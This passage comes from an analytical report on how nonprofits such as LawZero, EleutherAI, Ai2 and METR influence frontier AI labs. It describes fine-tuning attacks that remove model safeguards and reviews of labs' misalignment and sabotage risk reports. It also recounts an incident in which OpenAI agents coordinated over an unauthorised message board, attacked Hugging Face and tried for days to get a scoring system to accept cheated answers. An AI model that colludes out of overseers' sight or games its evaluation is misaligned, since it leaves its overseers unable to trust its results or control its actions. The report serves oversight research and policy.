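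As a cheaper experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their method. If it became more honest and reasoned more accurately than the original, that would be evidence for the approach. The safety argument would not fully apply, since the model might keep drives it had picked up from imitating people. Even so, a good result might persuade a frontier lab to pay for the full version, much as OpenAI's early work on human feedback gave richer companies something to build on. This looks like the most promising plan for a lab of LawZero's size.

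Delays are harder to solve with money. If the first products appear in 2027, companies will still need months to test them. Checking also slows agents down, because each decision needs at least two estimates from the Predictor, and more if the Explainer has to work through several possibilities. Companies could limit the delay by checking only actions with serious consequences, as Lu and Bengio propose, but someone would have to decide in advance which actions those are.

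### Would companies want an AI that doesn't act?

Customers increasingly pay for agents that carry out tasks, and critics can argue that a system without goals will lose to one that runs experiments, uses tools and learns from the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can take actions even if the Predictor doesn't. Ordinary software could search the web, run code or pass a task to another company's agent, and the Predictor would evaluate each step.

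This is a good answer to the charge that Scientist AI would be useless, but it is an incomplete safety argument because the theorem covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of complete agents, which most customers would buy, to future work. In the meantime, a company that combined the Predictor with an untrusted agent would rely on the guardrail to catch everything the agent did wrong, including unintentional mistakes, which the theorem does not cover.

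### Depending on governments

If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have provided about six times the US$35 million that LawZero had raised by August 2025. Riehl reports that LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures". Its website now mentions only market pressures and thanks its government partners in the same sentence.

Public funders can change their minds, as the United States did in 2025 when it stopped almost all its support for the drug partnerships. They may also want something in return. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the grant as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity and build AI "on Canadian terms". That goal doesn't conflict with safety, but it could pull LawZero towards local data centres and products for Canadian businesses when persuading a lab in San Francisco might do more good.

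LawZero can fairly reply that every source of money has drawbacks. Investors would have wanted a return, and the private donors had given far less. Two government funders are safer than one, and neither Canada nor Germany has much reason to protect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since none of them is based in either country.

Governments, unlike donors, can also help LawZero by requiring an independent guardrail on any AI agent their ministries buy. WHO's recommendation helped pretomanid in much the same way, but WHO had not funded that drug's development. Canada and Germany would be judging a product they had paid for, so their endorsement would persuade other buyers only if someone independent had tested the product first.

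## EleutherAI and Ai2: open models and tools that companies can copy

The nonprofits EleutherAI and Ai2 publish their models along with the data, code and tests behind them, so they could influence companies that never use the models. A frontier lab has little use for a small nonprofit model, but it can read how the nonprofit built it and apply the same method to its own models. LawZero, by contrast, can change what companies' agents do only if those companies install its system.

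### What a company can take for free

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, but they can't tell from the weights what data the developer trained it on. A fully open model comes with its training data and code, and often with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Another lab can then change one step, repeat the training, and measure how the resulting model differs.

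Suppose a nonprofit finds that leaving certain documents out of the training data makes a model safer. A company can take the software that finds those documents, run it on its own data and check the result with the nonprofit's test. The company avoids paying for the research and doesn't need permission. TB Alliance also let several companies make its drug, but each needed a licence, so TB Alliance knew who they were and could set terms. A nonprofit that gives its method away has no such control, so companies may copy it without telling anyone or copy only the easy part.

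### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Most chatbots learn dangerous facts during pre-training and then learn to refuse questions about them. This protection is weak once the weights are public, because users can remove it by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on their own examples). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo the protections that earlier researchers had tried. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to see whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the facts.

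The researchers chose biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling dangerous material, they used a public test called WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover harmless but closely related knowledge. A language model extracted characteristic terms from papers on these subjects. Any training document containing at least two of the terms was flagged, and a small classifier could then review the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

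In the version that worked best, the researchers dropped every suspect document, about 8 percent of the total, from the main phase of training. They used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, which had a higher share of specialist text. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips and added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The models differed only in the filtering and other safeguards, so any difference in their scores could be attributed to those measures.

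The filtered models did little better than guessing on the dangerous-knowledge questions without a list of possible answers. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. A stricter filter, which also dropped every suspect document from the final phase of training, slightly lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article about the study. This is a very small loss, though the researchers acknowledge that standard tests could miss other effects of removing so much text.

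### How well the filtering held up

To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from relevant scientific papers. After 10,000 steps, the models had learned some of the missing biology but still scored well below the unfiltered model. The same attack soon defeated circuit breaking, an alternative protection that scrambles a model's internal processing when it starts on a forbidden topic. Circuit breaking failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a harmless user might.

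Ten thousand steps is a big improvement on a few hundred, but running them took only about 17 hours on two chips, so O'Brien and colleagues don't expect the cost of computing to stop an attacker. They think finding good documents may be harder, since the WMDP tests and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

Filtering was much less effective when the attacker supplied the facts. Given a paper's abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious weakness now that so many AI agents can search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

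The team also published a failed idea, which can spare other labs from trying it. They had hoped that training a model on deliberately false biology would protect it further, but this often raised its score on the dangerous-knowledge test.

By autumn 2026 the lead author, Kyle O'Brien (2026), worried that the study had painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". In 2025 he had reasoned that a model offers little extra help to attackers who can already look up the relevant facts, but he now thinks he was judging by the chatbots of the time. AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously even though he already knows how to code, and agents could similarly help an attacker who already has the right documents.

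### Which companies filter, and why they started

Several companies had mentioned filtering before the study came out or at about the same time. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The dates below show when each company's filtering became public, so the work must have begun earlier.

| Company | What it reported | Public by | Did the study prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
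| Google, Meta | Some filtering of harmful content | 2025 | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic | Some filtering, and later an experiment of its own | 2025 | Very unlikely |
| OpenAI | Filtering for gpt-oss, an open-weight model | August 2025 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Removal of hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Possible, but no direct evidence |

The study can't have led OpenAI to filter the data for gpt-oss, because EleutherAI already cited OpenAI's report when it announced its own results. Anthropic's experiment used different methods and reached broadly similar conclusions, so Anthropic would probably have learned most of this without EleutherAI. O'Brien adds that OpenAI has reported negative results from filtering, which nobody has yet reconciled with EleutherAI's and Anthropic's results.

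EleutherAI's main contribution was publishing the details of its filtering. None of the companies had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they knew that removing it worked. EleutherAI attributes this secrecy to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data. The secrecy also makes the study's influence hard to trace, because a company that adopted EleutherAI's filter would have good reason not to disclose it.

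Moonshot, a Chinese company, is the most interesting case because it released its model's weights, the situation the study examined. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

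Moonshot also published a comparison like EleutherAI's. A version trained without the precautions solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. The released version failed about twice as often but still solved most of them. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch, Maier (2026) praises Moonshot for publishing the numbers but calls the effect more modest than the company's framing suggests.

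The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier reports that the company removed the material from the middle and final stages of training, so the model may have retained what it learned about hacking earlier. EleutherAI filtered from the beginning. Hacking may also be harder to separate from useful skills, because finding bugs in order to fix them requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

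Moonshot may have read the study, but the wider fear of AI hacking explains its choice at least as well as an academic paper about biology does. A week before Moonshot's announcement, that fear had led China to propose banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. The proposal itself probably wasn't the cause, because training decisions take longer than a week.

Meta took a different approach that same month. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) credits additional safety training after pre-training and does not mention filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that protections added at that stage were the easiest to remove. If Meta relied mainly on such protections, it did not apply the study's main finding, which was freely available.

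EleutherAI probably did not cause any frontier lab to start filtering. It may have made some companies more confident in the method, though there is no direct evidence of that either. O'Brien worries that companies will be too confident and treat filtering as a complete solution because it is cheap and sounds reassuring. When he posted this on the forum LessWrong, one reader who had seen little about filtering from developers of open models asked which companies he meant. If that reader is right, overconfidence is not the main problem yet, because too few companies are using filtering.

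### How shared testing software becomes a standard

Companies also use EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs many published tests on a model in a uniform way. Uniformity is useful because the same questions can produce very different scores, so two labs could test the same model honestly and disagree about what it knows. WMDP-Bio, for example, offers four possible answers to each question, so guessing should earn 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earned 46 percent. Scores also changed when they hid the list of answers and measured the probability the model assigned to each one.

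The harness has default settings for such choices. O'Brien and colleagues used these defaults for their tests of general ability, so other researchers can compare their own models directly. Hugging Face also used the harness for a public leaderboard launched in 2023. Developers who wanted a place on the leaderboard had to accept its scores, and those who reported results from other software were likely to be asked why their scores differed. Developers adopted the harness without a legal requirement because it became more useful to each of them as others adopted it.

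The harness has less influence on frontier labs, which increasingly advertise their models' performance as agents. Maier notes that Moonshot ran Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and compared it with rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own runs. Moonshot also relied heavily on tests it had written itself. A shared standard would make such comparisons fairer, but each company can currently choose the conditions that suit it.

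People mostly use the harness to measure ability, so its spread has done more for honest comparison than for safety. Companies also gave up nothing to use it. It is harder to persuade companies to adopt tests of dangerous abilities, which METR specialises in, because a bad result could delay a product. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison as Moonshot, showing results with and without the safety measures. If customers or governments came to expect that, a shared test could put pressure on a lab whose precautions did very little.

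### Ai2's models and its training recipe

Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, has more money and a broader purpose than EleutherAI. Its main language models are called Olmo (originally OLMo). With the third generation, in November 2025, it published what it calls the entire "model flow". Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* explains that this lets researchers trace the finished model back to its training data.

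A Georgia Tech team traced a model's grasp of social situations to particular kinds of text in Olmo's training data. Dialogue-heavy writing about relationships had an outsized influence, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. Researchers could use the same approach to look for the sources of deception or flattery. They couldn't do this with an ordinary open-weight model because they wouldn't have its training data.

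Companies have copied more from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that Ai2 published in November 2024. It trains an existing base model, such as Meta's Llama, on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and is rewarded only when it is right. Ai2 called this last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name now used across the industry.

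Ai2 deserves more credit for the name and the public instructions than for the idea. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Frontier labs would have trained their models this way without Ai2. University researchers and smaller companies gained more from Ai2's work because they could start from working code.

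Like OpenAI's training from human feedback, Tülu 3's training method spread because it improves the product. The method is a simple form of the trial-and-error training that LawZero's design for Scientist AI rules out. A nonprofit can therefore get its method copied without making the industry any safer. Ai2 has never presented its models mainly as safer alternatives, so it would be unfair to judge it as though it had.

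In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for scientists, with NVIDIA providing slightly more than half. That is a large grant for academic research but very small compared with a frontier lab's budget. NVIDIA also donated computing power to LawZero. It has a commercial reason to support these projects because it sells chips to almost everyone who trains a model.

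Ai2's latest releases suggest that it is concentrating on researchers rather than trying to match the frontier labs. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models, the largest of which has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. In Ai2's Hugging Face version of the announcement, also titled *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) compares the models with Pythia, a set EleutherAI released in 2023. Pythia became one of the most widely used sets of its kind because researchers could follow its models through training and see when they memorised text or gained an ability. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a small, fully open agent for online research.

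Ai2's open models and tools are good for studying AI on a university budget. They put no competitive pressure on OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so Ai2 can influence those companies only if their researchers choose to read and copy its work.

### Does open release help the wrong people?

Critics object that anyone can use an open model, including people who want one without safeguards. The University of Oxford notes in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that many governments worry about this, because developers cannot recall a model once it is released. A company can change or switch off a model it hosts if it discovers a dangerous flaw, but if the weights are public, thousands of copies may already be on other people's computers.

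The trade outlet Forkast describes a test in which models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and users could have removed even stronger safeguards.

This objection is strong against Moonshot and Meta but much weaker against EleutherAI and Ai2, because someone planning a crime has little reason to choose a small research model when far better ones are free to download. O'Brien and colleagues also took some care. Their models are less capable than other open models of similar size, and they did not publish the documents their filter removed.

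The objection also applies, more subtly, to the methods. Tülu 3's complete recipe and working code save time and money for anyone who wants to turn a base model into a useful assistant, whatever their attitude to safety. Ai2 may therefore have slightly narrowed the gap between frontier labs and less careful developers. The effect is probably small, since well-funded companies such as DeepSeek worked out similar methods independently, but it would grow if Ai2 came closer to the frontier.

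Defenders of open release reply that outside researchers need models they can inspect. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers had to control the training data to show that filtering alone made the difference, which no customer of a closed model could have done. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for one of the study's models, lists 18 models, many with checkpoints, so other researchers can try to break the filtering without paying to train new ones.

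Researchers who use a company's model are subject to its rules. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could have quietly worsened answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped it after criticism. O'Brien reports that safeguards on the company's Fable model now flag some of his work on making training runs more efficient, even though his research is about safety, so he has to use a weaker model. He doesn't yet know how much this will slow him down. Konwinski wants a large open research project funded by public and charitable money, but accepts that it would never match the biggest labs' budgets.

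The reply is a good defence of small, fully open models, which are useful for research and add little to what criminals can already get. It is less convincing for releasing the weights of a model near the frontier. Attackers would need only the weights, but researchers would also need the training data to repeat the experiments that make openness most valuable. Companies could instead let researchers inspect such a model on the company's own computers, though the company would then decide who got access.

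Model size also remains a problem for the nonprofits. Filtering worked in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but a much larger one might infer the missing facts from the other science it has learned. O'Brien wants to measure how the effect changes with model size, which would require training a series of increasingly expensive models. Frontier labs could afford to run the experiment but would have little reason to publish the details.

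## METR: changing company practice by testing and proposing standards

METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, offers companies tests and proposed rules rather than a model to copy or install, so it has never needed anything like a frontier lab's budget. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leading OpenAI's early work on training from human feedback. According to METR, the team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

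### Promises with conditions attached

By the summer of 2023, several AI companies had told the White House that they would test their models for certain dangerous abilities, but they had said much less about what they would do if a model had them. That September, ARC Evals (now METR) proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that developers state in advance which abilities their safeguards could handle and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. People now usually call a document that sets out these limits a safety framework.

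ARC Evals wanted each framework to name the dangerous abilities, the protections those abilities would require, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer would also have to say whether it would pause if its protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments.

In one of the proposal's examples, a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user, including its own staff, could get that help, or stop using the model, even internally. It would also need security good enough to keep anyone from stealing the weights. If its security fell short, it would have to protect the weights as well as possible and stop developing more models with this ability until its security improved.

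ARC Evals hoped this would appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought that fear premature, because developers would pause once tests found something alarming, but not before. But the plan works only if the tests give clear results. ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new, and that tests might miss real dangers or raise constant false alarms.

### How the idea spread

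| Date | Step | METR's part |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first company policy | Gave advice; Anthropic credited it with the idea |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its proposal | Wrote it |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Unclear |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign commitments in Seoul | Indirect |
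| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general AI models | Indirect |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Indirect |

ARC Evals seems to have had the idea first, although Anthropic's policy came out a week before ARC Evals' proposal, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ARC Evals had already been consulting several parties about the idea, and when Anthropic announced its policy, it thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach that inspired it. Companies seldom give a nonprofit such direct credit, and Anthropic then had little reason to flatter such a small team.

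Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy then encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. This is plausible, though Anthropic is praising its own influence. Governments were also putting pressure on companies. Britain was preparing the first international summit on AI safety, and its technology secretary took up the phrase "responsible scaling" that autumn. OpenAI would probably have published some policy on catastrophic risk without METR. METR's more distinctive contribution was the policies' shared structure, in which a test result triggers a particular response.

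The signatories in Seoul included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They promised to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. METR has since published a comparison of the frameworks, so readers can see which companies left parts out.

### From promise to legal duty

ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that voluntary promises would not be enough and should serve as practice for regulation. To some extent they did. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers in California to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies that sign the code of practice agree to write a framework as a way of complying. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis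 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three.

METR's idea has already made it into law, and DNDi hopes for something similar with its contract clauses and the Pandemic Agreement. But the link between METR and the laws is indirect. Lawmakers had company frameworks to consult, and Anthropic lobbied for SB 53.

The laws leave a great deal to the companies, which mostly set their own thresholds. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue. A company can also write one document for the law and keep its more ambitious promises in another that it is free to change, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a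 campaigner on AI policy, complained that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Calvin's complaint seems more serious after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could use them.

### What Anthropic removed in 2026

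For two and a half years, Anthropic's policy affected how it released models. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, and says its policy led it to develop them.

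According to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy also committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its new safety roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and will grade itself on them, but it says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

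In its explanation, Anthropic says its models had started passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety, and it doubts that any company could meet the highest levels alone, citing a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part.

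Ambiguous tests are a poor reason for dropping a commitment to pause. A company can treat an unclear result as though the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. But ASL-3 was a burden Anthropic could bear and a long pause would not be, so competition was probably the main reason. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

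In Anthropic's defence, ARC Evals' 2023 proposal allowed a developer to keep going if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But a developer using that exception had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic removed its promise to stop before it had to make that admission. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which partly make up for this because they must discuss any gap between its actual safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. This is a much weaker constraint than a duty to stop, but the reports are more informative than anything most of its rivals publish.

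OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how outsiders review the reports. Some of these changes may be improvements, but thresholds do not constrain a company much if it can rewrite them whenever it likes.

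So companies kept the parts of METR's idea that involve testing and publishing, and governments began to require them. But companies dropped the part that could have made a lab lose its lead once following it became difficult.

### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's best-known test result is a trend line. In March 2025 it introduced a measure called the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve:

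chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. These times measure how difficult the tasks are for people, and the model might take two minutes or a whole night.

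METR found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or more than tripling each year. It later found generally similar rates on nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, computer use and self-driving.

The time-horizon trend became popular because anyone can picture an hour's work, whereas most benchmarks give a percentage that means little to outsiders. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project have used it to estimate when AI might automate research, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites it too. The trend has influenced how people talk about AI, but it is much harder to find a company that has changed or delayed a model because of its time horizon.

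Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline figure overstates what the models can do. METR had scored its tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Among tasks that took people at least a minute, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and the article suggests that this should have been the main result. This is a fair objection to treating the horizon as a measure of what a model could do in an office. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR found that success was rising at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The objection also concerns models from early 2025. By June 2026, METR (2026) was reporting that agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take a person weeks.

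METR now has the opposite problem of running out of tasks that are hard enough. That same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

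For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. As tests become less able to settle the question, METR depends more and more on information that only the company has.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's written safety arguments since October 2025, when it assessed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the people using them (METR, 2025). Anthropic had put that risk at "very low but not negligible".

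The most important of these reviews, published on 20 October 2026, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that this way of assessing risk would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

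If METR is right, the reassurance will expire as the models improve, and by its own measure they improve very quickly.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

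METR's review also showed outsiders what Anthropic had been saying privately, which they would not otherwise have known. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

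### The investigation at OpenAI

In August 2026 METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had used an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a separate summary with the same title that the agents spent days trying to get the test's scoring system to accept answers they had reached by cheating.

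METR also used the incident to propose that companies log all such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation, The Decoder reported. The aim is to learn what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents at the major companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

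On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a plan for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with its first six reports. The timing fits METR's proposal, but OpenAI had ample reason to publish something like this anyway, because it had just had the most embarrassing safety failure in its history and was facing questions from politicians. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee about the incident and the pattern behind it, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The invitation shows that the subcommittee was paying attention to METR, but it isn't evidence that anyone had adopted METR's proposals.

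### Access on the companies' terms

METR can't compel a company to show it anything, and the terms it accepts vary a good deal.

| Work, 2026 | What METR could see | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Could redact; METR flagged redactions that mattered |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company answers and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text |
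| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Research speed-up, November | Extensive private data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR did the Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement, as METR (2026) notes, so a fee could not have swayed it.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees have. 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. These terms are a large improvement on those METR had earlier accepted for the October review.

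But METR's greater access has not given outside readers more evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in the middle of a race, but the removal leaves readers having to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

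In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks the independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research centre where some lab staff also have desks. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with ties like these. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants.

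The social ties are a weakness, but METR's verdicts so far do not seem to have been softened by them. METR's lack of authority is the bigger problem. If its criticism became too damaging, Anthropic could legally replace it with a more lenient reviewer, and METR's staff must know that.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" AI labs is premature. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was one of the OpenAI investigators, but the essay gives only her personal views. An auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but no such rules exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on that test. A stronger legal position would not solve this problem. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can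 argue over it. The redactions in November were a step in the wrong direction by that standard.

### Has a verdict ever changed a release?

There is no public case in which a frontier lab cancelled, delayed or restricted a model because METR told it to.

METR's reviews have led to changes in company documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because the company had revised the report after the first. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR (2026) expected the public version to change in response. A better-argued report helps outsiders see what the company is relying on, but customers could use the same model before and after the revision.

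Companies have also slowed down for other reasons. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. METR helped the public understand one of those incidents, but the companies had plenty of reason to act on their own agents' behavior. Amodei lists the delay of a Mythos model among the steps that cost Anthropic money and presents it as the company's own decision. In June, METR said it needed more time and information to assess Mythos 5 confidently, but there was no sign that Anthropic held the model back to provide them.

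METR's better claim to have changed a release is indirect. Anthropic shipped models with ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because its policy required them, and it had taken the idea for that policy from ARC Evals. Anthropic might well have built some protection against biological weapons anyway because it was already worried about them, but the policy probably made the protection stronger and got it ready sooner.

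METR knows far more about testing models than OpenAI's part-time Safety and Security Committee, but the committee has the legal right to stop a release, and OpenAI has reportedly agreed to its requests for delays. METR also lacks the leverage WHO had with pretomanid, when donors based their funding on WHO's advice. No government or large customer has yet said it will refuse a model METR has not cleared.

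## The rival routes: a safety-minded company, or staff inside the labs

METR depends on companies that can end its access at any time. A competitor or a lab's own researchers may have more influence over what the lab does, so a nonprofit's influence should be compared with what its staff and donors could have had elsewhere. A LawZero researcher could work at Anthropic instead, and a METR donor could invest in a start-up that sells safety tools.

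### Anthropic's case for a company

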